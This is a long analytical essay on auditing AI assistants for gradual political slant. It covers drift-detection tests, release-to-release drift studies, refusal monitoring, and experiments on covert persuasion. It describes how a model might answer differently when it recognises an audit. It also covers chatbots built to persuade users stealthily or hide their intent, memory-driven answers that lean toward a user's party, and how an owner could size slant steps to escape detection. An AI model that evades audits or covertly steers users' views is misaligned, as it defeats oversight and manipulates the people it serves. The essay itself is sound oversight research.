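Kröger and Barkett adapted a test for any change in how a model answers, without scoring slant. They store a first batch of answers to a few open-ended questions and later collect a second batch. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times, repeating the measurement each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce batches as dissimilar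 as the real ones, the test reports a change.

The test was tried on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 by altering the system prompt. Some altered prompts gave the model a religious identity. Others made it a believer in a conspiracy theory and told it to let this belief guide its answers without mentioning it. The test questions for these prompts covered general politics, not the theory. Accuracy was between 95 and 100 percent in every experiment. Overall, the test caught 444 of 454 altered prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had not changed.

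Those were single large steps, comparable to a sudden slant, so the experiments can't show how small a tilt the test would catch. The first batch stays fixed and serves as a reference version, which should help against gradual slant. But the test also detects differences that don't matter politically. Kröger and Barkett cite earlier work in which even typing errors in a system prompt produced detectable changes. After a year of ordinary improvements, the test would therefore report a change whether or not the answers leaned differently on taxes.

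They also do not solve the problem of repeated testing. If an unchanged assistant were tested monthly at a 5 percent threshold, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46 percent.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, allow for repeated checks by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and gives each prompt to both a certified baseline model and the current one. A scoring program rates both answers, and the auditor uses a small neural network, trained on earlier scores, to bet on how the scores will differ. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the stake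 reaches 20.

They tested this on toxic language, using three open models whose safety training they had undone with further training. Even for the altered versions closest to the original, the test detected the change almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed only hundreds to detect larger changes. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent.

The test by Richter and colleagues also has a tolerance setting, without which an auditor would get an alarm at almost every update. But if the auditor applies the tolerance between neighbouring releases, a gradual campaign can stay within it every month and continue indefinitely. Applying a tolerance equivalent to 0.1 SD to the certified baseline caps the total change at about 0.1 SD. They designed the test for this baseline comparison, which also requires somebody to keep the certified model running.

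### What "no change" means

An audit can miss a change, so Kaplan's test reports how large a change it could have missed. He first checked the test by sampling every model twice on every question and comparing the two samples, where the true difference was zero. On questions about whether a model seeks more resources or influence than it needs, the samples differed by 0.6 percentage points on average across 40 versions of the models. The 95 percent intervals wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance.

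Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the change that a test at the 5 percent level would catch 80 percent of the time, or 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six paraphrases each, it ranged from about 3 to 11 points. It was smallest for a model that gave the desired answer about 95 percent of the time, because its answers varied little, and largest for a model whose answers were more evenly split. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better scoring model would hardly help, since the scorer accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

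A sudden slant of 0.6 SD moves 23 percent of answers across the old average, while a gradual step of 0.05 SD moves 2 percent. A test that could detect a shift of 8 to 11 points, as Kaplan's did for the more evenly split model, would catch the sudden slant immediately but miss every gradual step if it compared each release only with the previous one. If it compared each release with a fixed reference version, it would detect the gradual slant at about the fifth or sixth release.

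When Kaplan finds no drift, he reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 percent confidence interval. If an estate-tax audit with a standard error of 0.05 measured a difference of exactly zero, the range would be ±0.08 SD. If the audit compares the current release with a reference version, the auditor can say that the total tilt is probably below 0.08 SD. If each monthly audit compares only neighbouring releases, the twelve ranges add up, and a regulator who accepts "no significant change since the last version" every month could miss a total tilt of almost 1 SD over the year.

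### Keeping something to compare with

An auditor can compare the current assistant with the old model's recorded answers or with a working copy of the old model. Recorded answers cost little to collect, and outsiders can collect them without the company's cooperation, so an owner who slants the assistant cannot alter them. A working copy can also answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time, but usually only the company can keep one.

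Honest answers also change over time. If Congress lowers the threshold for the estate tax in January, a good assistant will answer differently in February, and an audit that compares its answers with last year's will record the difference. The auditor can reduce the problem by describing the tax within each question, so that the facts stay the same. This works less well when an event changes what people should reasonably think about the tax.

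If the judge scoring the answers is a language model and its provider updates it, the scoring scale can shift even though the assistant hasn't changed. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, so the auditor should either freeze the judge or rescore the old answers with the new one. In Kaplan's experiments, readings of the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

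A company can also keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old version while everybody else moves to the new one. Both groups see the same news and ask about the same events, so changes in the world don't confound the comparison. If the company kept a million users on the old version and one in a thousand asked about the estate tax each month, it would have about 1,000 answers to compare, slightly more than the audit in the example. It could also survey both groups to see whether their opinions had diverged.

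A held-back group has to stay on the old version for months, much longer than the A/B test OpenAI ran before launching the flattering GPT-4o. That is hard to sustain because these users miss improvements and may need security fixes. Both versions may also search the web, so a slant in the shared search results would reach both groups and not show up in the comparison. And since the company runs the experiment, the experiment doesn't protect users if the company itself is steering them.

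A frozen reference and a held-back group both measure the total difference between the old answers and the new ones, without separating deliberate slant from natural drift. A company might reasonably want to correct a large difference whatever caused it. An auditor who doesn't need to establish intent can stop allowing for drift. In the estate-tax example, the alarm then comes at about the third release instead of about the tenth, provided the drift is small or happens to move in the same direction as the slant. But this also produces more alarms about changes that nobody planned.

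### Questions the audit never asked

The arithmetic so far assumes that the auditor is asking about the estate tax. If 800 answers were spread over 20 political topics, each audit would include 40 on the tax. The standard error for that topic would rise to 0.22 SD, and even a sudden tilt of 0.6 SD would score only 2.7. Averaging all the topics together would be worse, because a tilt of 0.6 SD on one of twenty moves the average by 0.03 SD. Similarly, in a preliminary run by Kaplan, clear shifts in two of seven traits left the overall score unchanged.

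Asking 800 questions on each of the 20 topics solves this, but requires 16,000 answers per audit. Under the three-standard-error rule, the 20 topics together would then produce a false alarm about once every year and a half. But someone still has to choose the topics, and a person trying to steer users can slant answers on a subject that isn't on the list, or slant only the answers to certain users, such as those who mention that they own a farm.

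A fixed set of questions also becomes known, and an owner who has seen it can leave those answers alone and slant the others. The auditor can keep part of the set secret and write new questions each month, but new questions can only be compared over time if a working copy of the reference model exists. Abbas and colleagues combine persistent and fresh questions, so their method depends on access to such a copy, which outsiders usually lack.

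An assistant's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three-quarters was subtly harmful, then tested its tendency to seek resources and influence for itself. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its score differed by about 1 point from that of a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points. An auditor who tests an assistant only with reasoning on could report no change while users of a faster, cheaper mode receive very different answers.

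The assistant may also treat an auditor differently from a user. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. Answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted as much as the rest, so recognising a test did not seem to affect his results. But his models had no reason to hide anything. A misaligned model that recognised an audit could give unslanted answers until the audit ended, and an owner could arrange the same for any account that sends 800 questions about one tax. Auditors can make this harder by spreading their questions over many ordinary accounts and wording them as real users do, for example by asking about the tax during a conversation about selling a parent's house.

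## How much chatbots drift from release to release, and what can be inferred from it

How soon an audit catches a gradual slant depends on how much an assistant's answers change when nobody is steering them. Researchers have begun to measure this by asking the same chatbots the same questions over weeks or months. They agree that the answers change, but not on whether they change in a consistent direction, and they have rarely been able to find the cause.

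### Political drift across versions

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp et al., 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, is the study that comes closest to looking for a gradual slant. It tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI once a week for 36 weeks on 200 questions about 12 political topics, drawn from real changes in regulation. The models mostly stayed neutral, but their answers moved increasingly to the right as the weeks passed. The shift was small overall but larger for some topics and models, and it often came with a new model version. The models also hedged more over time.

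The hedging makes the direction of the drift harder to interpret. Political tests usually place chatbots left of centre, and a left-leaning answer that becomes more cautious moves towards the middle, which registers as a move to the right. One way to check is to see whether answers that started on the right moved left over the same weeks, as they should have if the models were only becoming more cautious.

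Two other groups compared versions of OpenAI's models. Liu, Panwang and Gu, in *“Turning right”?*, used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that scores people on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. They repeated its 62 questions more than 3,000 times with each model, according to Desmarais in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*. Newer versions stayed in the libertarian-left quarter but sat further right within it. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, collected 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using dated version names so that they knew which model was answering. The newer models again appeared less left-leaning.

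The shifts are modest. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, an earlier paper from the same group, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) placed GPT-3.5 at −6.59 and GPT-4 at −5.40 on an economic axis that runs from −10 to 10. They called the difference negligible.

The quiz itself may have produced part of the trend. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn et al., 2025) analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that the Political Compass Test exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. If the test placed the starting point too far left, some of the later movement to the right is only a reduction in that error. The paper also found that measures of political bias often change with the wording of the prompt. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reviews other work in which models changed their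 positions once they could answer freely instead of picking an option, and in which their abstract positions did not predict how they would vote in actual referendums. A shift on the quiz is therefore weak evidence of a change in what users read when they ask about the estate tax.

The trend also does not hold everywhere. The LessWrong essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes scores from a similar test used by Tracking AI, where GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of all the models and the much older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and concluded that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much as politics shifted in Washington.

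An audit of open models, whose weights anyone can download, gives some idea of what drift without a political cause looks like. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) scored three successive generations of four model families on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. From one generation to the next, a score changed by 8.0 percentage points on average, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance alone. Scores fell in 47.5 percent of cases, almost as often as they rose.

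None of those tests measures political slant, but if answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD moves about 8 percent of them across the old average. The generations were about four months apart on average, so if the steps are random, the drift is roughly 0.1 SD a month. A campaign that shifted answers by 0.05 SD a month would then need 16 months to move them twice as far as chance typically does, and three years to move them three times as far, which is the margin the audit examples required for an alarm. Commercial assistants probably drift less than this, because their makers test them more and because the open families changed size and training data between generations.

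### Changes that nobody announced

Some of the drift happens in steps. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight of the models had no internet access, so campaign news could not reach them, and the researchers set the models' randomness to zero. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and tracked its distance from the average answer to the same question.

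The answers shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last shift affected only GPT-4o and happened because OpenAI had just pointed that name at a newer version. The first two are unexplained. On 3 September several Claude and GPT models changed together while Google's Gemini did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among them, although the team was requesting a fixed, dated version of it. Anthropic and OpenAI may have reacted to the same event, but the shared shift could also have come from the software the researchers used to send the questions.

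These steps show nothing about slant, because the distance measure captures how much answers changed but not whether they moved left or right. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to predict how men and women would vote both before and after 3 September, but afterwards it apologized first. The measure counts that as a change. The models also varied from day to day, even with randomness switched off, and Cen and colleagues could not find out why.

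Cen and colleagues used the companies' APIs, but most people use the apps, which add their own instructions and tools. Vasilyev used the apps and, twice a day for 30 days from 13 September 2026, asked five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic to score 40 actions by the last four US administrations from −5 (deeply harmful in the long run) to +5. When he asked the same chatbot twice in a row, its scores differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Scores given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points for every configuration except Mistral's, partly because the order of the list had changed.

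Three times in the month, a chatbot changed in a way its interface barely showed:

- Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app on 27 September. The most visible sign was a renamed option, but the average size of the scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50 and stayed down.
- On six days Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data. On exactly those days it wrote longer comments and rated proposed reforms as less effective, so Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name.
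- On five days in mid-September Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral. At its highest effort setting, the share of actions it scored as zero rose from 2.5 to 14.3 percent. This ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The published system prompt for Opus 5 had not changed since July.

The episode with Opus 5 shows how easily caution can be mistaken for a political shift. Its scores moved towards zero for all four administrations. Because the chatbots normally rated the actions of Obama and Biden as good on balance and those of both Trump terms as bad, asking only about Trump that week would have suggested a shift to the right, and asking only about Obama would have suggested a shift to the left.

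### Refusals on Israel and abortion

An assistant can also tilt what people learn by refusing to discuss something. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and counts the refusals. The text never changes, so any lasting change in refusals must come from the provider. In September 2025, overall refusal rates were low, at 1.2 percent for GPT-5 and 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1.

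On two subjects the rates jumped. On 18 August 2025 GPT-4.1 refused 20 percent of the pages about Israel's global image, and on 1 September it refused 60 percent, while GPT-5 did not change. In the week of 2 September, as Texas legislators debated a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from nothing to 20 percent. GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent soon afterwards. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5 was back to its usual level a week later. (Metaxa also worked on AI Watchman.)

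The numbers behind these percentages are small. Two Wikipedia pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", account for the whole rise in GPT-5. To check whether this was chance, Dai and colleagues submitted several pages 100 times each. They got 88 outright refusals and 12 evasions for "Abortion", 100 refusals for "History of abortion", and none for the unrelated page "Skilled worker". GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, though it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. They concluded that refusals had probably increased, and that a single run can mislead.

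OpenAI announced no policy change, so Dai and colleagues could only speculate about the reason. GPT-5's refusals cited "potentially dangerous procedural details", which would fit a company worried about lawsuits at least as well as one taking sides. A monthly audit could easily have missed the episode.

### Differences between users and between wordings

Two people who ask the same question on the same day can already get answers that lean differently. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races during the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, not told which answers were personalised, rated each answer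 from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party, so memory alone would put the answers given to a Democrat and a Republican about 0.20 SD apart on average. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The answers seemed to differ in emphasis, which is also how a careful slant would work. A shift of 0.10 SD is about two months of a gradual campaign, though the comparison is rough because the SD here describes a different set of questions from the estate-tax example. These results are preliminary and come from one short period.

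Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) reports on a study in which all 21 models shifted their answers towards the user's leaning. In the tests for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Grok went further than the other systems. After a conversation about abortion, its answers on gun control followed the user's position on abortion.

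How a question is asked affects a chatbot's stance at least as much as a new release does. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, prompting them in several ways. The model's stance changed with the prompt in 98 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Changing the language of the question had the largest effect.

| What differs | Difference between the answers | Source |
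|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same chatbot, same prompt, same day) | 0.27–0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5 | Vasilyev |
| 25 days between answers | 0.46–0.62 points (Mistral about 1.0) | Vasilyev |
| Another chatbot, same day | 0.67–0.88 points for most pairs | Vasilyev |
| ChatGPT's memory on instead of off | 0.10 SD towards the user's party | Algorithms+Elections Project |
| Form or language of the prompt | Stance changed in 98 of 216 cases | *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* |
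| Next generation of an open model | 8 percentage points on trust tests, up or down | Fan and colleagues |

For a user, a month of drift matters less than the choice of chatbot. An auditor can remove most of these differences by fixing the wording and using accounts without a history, but is then testing an assistant without memory, unlike the one regular users have. Personalisation also pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so among a balanced group of users its effects would largely cancel out in the average.

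### Innocent causes of a steady trend

Suppose an auditor has dealt with all this and finds that answers on the estate tax have moved against the tax in six releases in a row. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all six would go against the tax once in 64 tries. The auditor can reasonably conclude that something is pushing the answers, but several things besides deliberate steering could do so.

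New training data is the most obvious cause of drift. Each model learns from more recent text than the last, so if commentators have turned against a tax, the model's answers will probably follow. An assistant that searches the web picks up a change in the news even sooner, without a new release. The training method also matters. In *Value Drifts* (2025), training that favoured one side's answers on abortion raised the share of such answers by 68 percentage points with one method and by 7 with another. An engineer who switched methods for speed could therefore change a model's politics unintentionally.

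User feedback can also set the direction of a trend, because companies train on their users' ratings. According to Desmarais, Liu and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT's movement to the right might reflect a wider shift in society's political values, and they named changes in training data and updates to the chatbot as other possible causes. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* quotes them acknowledging that it is hard to isolate all the outside influences.

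Company policy is the explanation for drift that comes closest to deliberate slant. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30 percent less political bias than their predecessors, and it is still working to reduce the rest. If the earlier models leaned left, reducing that bias would move the models to the right over several releases. Companies also have a commercial reason to do this, because the Trump administration announced in July 2025 that the federal government would only buy models that were "ideologically neutral". For the first year, the data would look the same whether a company was openly correcting a left lean or secretly planning to keep moving its models right, past the middle.

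### What would tell steering from drift

A slant that serves one purpose should be narrow. Someone trying to defeat the estate tax gains nothing from changing the answers on gun control, whereas new training data or growing caution would affect many subjects. If answers on the estate tax shifted but those on the income tax did not, an auditor would have reason for suspicion, although a fierce public debate about the estate tax could cause the same pattern. The jump on Israel that AI Watchman reported was similarly narrow, since GPT-4.1's refusals on related topics remained fairly stable.

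An ideological campaign would move answers on unrelated subjects towards the same political side. Caution pulls answers towards the middle from both sides, while an ideological push also moves the answers that already favoured its side further out. But a deliberate campaign can have mixed effects. The updates to Grok in the summer of 2025 moved its answers to the right on most questions and to the left on about a third, so a mixed pattern doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign by the owner.

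When a chatbot's drift matches somebody's aims, that is weaker evidence of deliberate steering than it seems, because almost any drift suits someone. Suppose an auditor follows 20 topics through six releases, and each topic moves at random. The chance that at least one topic moves the same way every time is 47 percent, and the auditor can then easily find a donor or an official who would be pleased. The match means more if the auditor named the interested party and the direction before looking at the data. It also means more if the chatbot's owner has stated his aims, as Musk did. Even so, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that Grok 4.3 was more likely than Grok 3 to answer conservatives, and treats this as evidence that Grok's behaviour changed, not as evidence of why it changed.

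Timing is more informative when the movement falls between releases. *Changing Tunes* finds that political movement "often coincides" with new versions, but both a steering actor and an innocent engineer would change a model's training at a release. Movement in a model that nobody has officially updated must come from a change in the system prompt or the search results, a switch to another model under the same name, or some other change to the service. A slant that appeared shortly before a vote on the tax and disappeared afterwards would be more suspicious still, although the AI Watchman episodes suggest that a controversy in the news also makes companies more careful for reasons of their own.

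If a chatbot's published prompt is complete and has not changed, investigators can rule it out as the cause of a shift and look at training and search instead. But Opus 5 changed for five days while its prompt was dated July.

The only direct evidence of intent is in internal records, such as the instructions to raters, the weights on the reward signals, the tests a release had to pass, and the messages in which people argued about them. These records can also clear a company, as when OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward signal for a personality. Outsiders usually need a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator to see them. The records may also be ambiguous. An instruction to "reduce left-wing bias in answers on taxation" could come from someone who wanted balance or from someone who wanted to defeat the estate tax. If a misaligned model were responsible, there might be no such instruction.

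### Deniability and invisibility

Measurements suggest that noticing gradual slant is the easier part, although people usually worry about it because they expect nobody to notice. Nogueira and colleagues detected a small political trend with 200 questions a week. Cen and colleagues spent about $33,000 on four months of near-daily monitoring, and Vasilyev, an independent researcher, found three changes that the companies had not pointed out to him. If an assistant with hundreds of millions of users tilted by 0.6 SD over a year, someone who had kept its old answers would probably notice before the year ended.

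Proving that anyone slanted the chatbot on purpose would be much harder than detecting the slant. The owner could point to new training data, user feedback or a programme to reduce bias, all of which do shift chatbots' answers. Each monthly change would also be smaller than the difference between the answers two users get because of the chatbot's memory of them. The main advantage of gradual slant may therefore be that people who notice it cannot prove it was deliberate.

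Suppose an auditor starts with a 5 percent suspicion that somebody is steering an assistant, and that steering would certainly produce whichever pattern the auditor sees. If innocent causes would produce a steady one-way trend 30 percent of the time, seeing such a trend raises the suspicion to only 15 percent. If innocent causes would produce an overnight partisan jump 1 percent of the time, seeing the jump raises it to 84 percent. Few regulators or newspapers would accuse a company on a 15 percent suspicion.

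Deniability would also keep users from protecting themselves. In the experiments on discounting, a general warning about bias had no detectable effect, and people became much harder to persuade only when they suspected that somebody was trying to influence them. A company that convinced users that a slant was an accident of training would remove that suspicion.

The best objection is that sudden changes have turned out to be just as deniable. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why Opus 5 became neutral for five days, the shifts of September 2024 remain unexplained, and reporters could not establish what happened to America.gov. All of these changes happened overnight, and they were deniable because they were mild and the companies' systems are closed. A gradual campaign may even be harder to deny. It needs a dozen decisions instead of one, which gives colleagues more chances to object or keep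 a record, and a long run of changes in one direction is itself evidence that something is driving them.

This objection is right about mild changes, but gradual change still has an advantage when the total tilt is large. If the typical movement between generations in Fan and colleagues' audit carries over to politics, a jump of 0.6 SD on a single subject would be about three times that movement, and the owner would have to explain it. A step of 0.2 SD would look ordinary. An actor who cared mainly about deniability would therefore make each step about as large as normal drift and hide it in a major release. Smaller steps would reduce users' exposure without adding deniability. Three steps of 0.2 SD, four months apart, would give 4.8 SD-months of exposure in a year, compared with 3.9 for twelve monthly steps of 0.05 SD.

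Deniability is also less useful if nobody has to prove intent. A regulator could limit how far an assistant's answers on any subject may move from a reference version in a year, whatever the reason. But OpenAI's programme to reduce bias might breach such a limit too. A company that exceeded the limit could reply that its old version was the slanted one. To settle that argument, the regulator would have to decide what counts as a neutral answer about the estate tax, a question that comparing versions was supposed to avoid.

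## Whether small, covert slant changes what people believe

Even if nobody can prove that a company is steering its assistant, the company gains nothing unless the slanted answers change users' minds. Premise 4 is that small, covert slant does this and that its effects add up. Most experiments on AI persuasion can't test this premise, because a chatbot argues as hard as it can in a single conversation and participants give their opinions straight afterwards. One experiment from November 2026 comes much closer to testing it.

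### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued quietly

Kalla and colleagues (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups:

- The covert group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot stealthily argued against the view that the person had held at the start.
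- The control group used the same chatbot without this modification.
- The open group also used the unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

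The covert chatbot could slant its answers only when a user raised the policy, so how much slant a person received depended on how often they raised it. If the policy had been the estate tax, somebody who asked only for recipes and help with emails would have received none. The average of 0.034 SD could therefore mean that most people heard the arguments and barely moved. It could also mean that one person in ten heard them and moved by 0.34 SD, about as far as after an open conversation. If few people had raised the policy, a national argument about it would multiply the average effect, but if most had already heard the chatbot's arguments and barely moved, it would add little.

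The estimate is also imprecise. With three groups of equal size, the standard error of a comparison would be about 0.04 SD, or about 0.03 if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier opinions. The true effect could then be zero or as large as about 0.1 SD, but not close to 0.36.

Fading explains only part of the gap. Some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the end, whereas the open conversation was recent. If 39 percent of an effect remains after a month, as in the studies of how long persuasion lasts, about half of the persuasion delivered evenly over eight weeks would remain at the end. Correcting for this would double the covert effect to about 0.07 SD, still a fifth of the open one.

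A better explanation is that covert slant leaves less room for argument, since an answer that has to pass for a neutral explanation of the estate tax can't contain 300 words of reasons to abolish it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems openly argue for British policy positions and compared them with laypeople and champion debaters. The AI moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved them by about 8. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the AI was limited to short replies at human typing speed, its effect fell by about 4 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage came from the quantity of facts it could present.

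*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference within one experiment. Models told to argue for a side persuaded people, while models that provided information with whatever lean they naturally had produced no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth caring about. A deliberate tilt of 0.6 SD probably falls somewhere between a natural lean and an instruction to argue, so this result doesn't settle whether such a tilt persuades people, but it makes a measurable effect on readers from a single step of 0.05 SD unlikely.

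### What the eight weeks leave open

The covert chatbot's instruction stayed the same throughout, so the experiment is closer to a sudden slant that nobody reverses than to a gradual one. Users might respond differently to a slant that grows, because they might get used to the milder answers and then accept the harsher ones, as in the usual explanation for the power of small steps. But a growing slant is also weaker for most of the year, and no chatbot experiment compares sudden and gradual slants.

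The chatbot also opposed each person's own view. Someone campaigning against the estate tax would instead push everyone the same way, disagreeing with the tax's supporters and agreeing with its opponents. The experiment measured only the effect of disagreement. Agreement can't convert anyone, but it could keep wavering opponents of the tax from changing their minds, and users are less likely to complain about an assistant that shares their opinion.

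Finally, the experiment covered one economic policy for eight weeks. People have often heard the main arguments about a much-debated policy, and their party may have told them what to think. A slant on a subject few people have considered, such as how to regulate a new medical technology, might have more effect, as open persuasion did on the Massachusetts ballot measure.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

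Other experiments have found that an undisclosed slant does shift people's views. The earliest used writing assistants, which suggest the next words as a person types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant built on a GPT-3-generation language model, which the researchers had set up to argue either that social media was good or that it was bad. Another 500 people judged the posts. Participants' posts and their answers to an attitude survey afterwards both shifted toward the assistant's opinion.

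*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes how a team at Cornell University repeated the idea in two larger experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026. Participants wrote about questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote, while the assistant's suggestions favoured one answer. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes moved by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

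If the standard deviation of opinions on such a scale is typically a little over one point, half a point is about 0.4 SD. That is as large as the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week experiment, and more than ten times the effect of the covert chatbot.

Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that his team had warned people about the bias either before or after the task and that "nothing helped". In the experiments on discounting, by contrast, a warning that somebody may have prompted an AI to persuade cut the AI's effect by nearly half. Warnings may have failed in Naaman's study because people writing a post with the assistant's help are partly arguing for its position themselves, whereas someone reading a chatbot's argument can argue back.

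People may not argue back much with a chatbot either. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in persuading a machine. This would help someone who steers users with an assistant that argues openly enough for them to notice the disagreement. It matters less for a slant that works by leaving things out, since the answer contains nothing to argue with.

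### Covert promotion of books

The clearest measurements of how much concealment weakens persuasion come from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a Kindle book to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of these guesses that were correct, with participants who noticed no bias scored as zero.

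| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

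Concealing its intent to persuade roughly halved the chatbot's influence. Compared with the search page, open persuasion raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 38.8 points, and concealed persuasion raised it by 18.3. The share who noticed any bias was 22.3 percent with open persuasion and 14.6 percent with concealed persuasion, so most people missed the bias in both versions. Most people in both groups also kept to their choice after learning which books were sponsored. When the researchers revealed this and offered a dollar in exchange for the chosen book, the share who preferred the book fell by about 5 points from roughly a third.

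A steering actor would find this encouraging, but choosing a book is an easy case. People have no settled opinion about an unfamiliar novel, and no rival party argues against it. The chatbot also spoke at the moment of decision, so its influence had no time to fade. An assistant that slants its answers on the evening before a referendum is in a similar position, but one that tilts them by 0.05 SD a month, starting a year before the vote, leaves time for its influence to fade.

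### Receiving and accepting

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller that helps reconcile the two sets of results. To change someone's mind, a message must first reach them, and then they must accept it. In the writing and shopping experiments, every participant received the slant because the researchers assigned them a task on the slanted subject. In the eight-week experiment, people received it only if they happened to raise the policy.

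Anyone who controls a popular assistant can reach many people, but can't count on them to ask about a particular tax. They could reach more people on that subject by having the assistant raise it, for instance when a user asks about a parent's will. That would make the slant easier to notice, as happened in an extreme form when Grok answered questions about baseball by bringing up South African politics.

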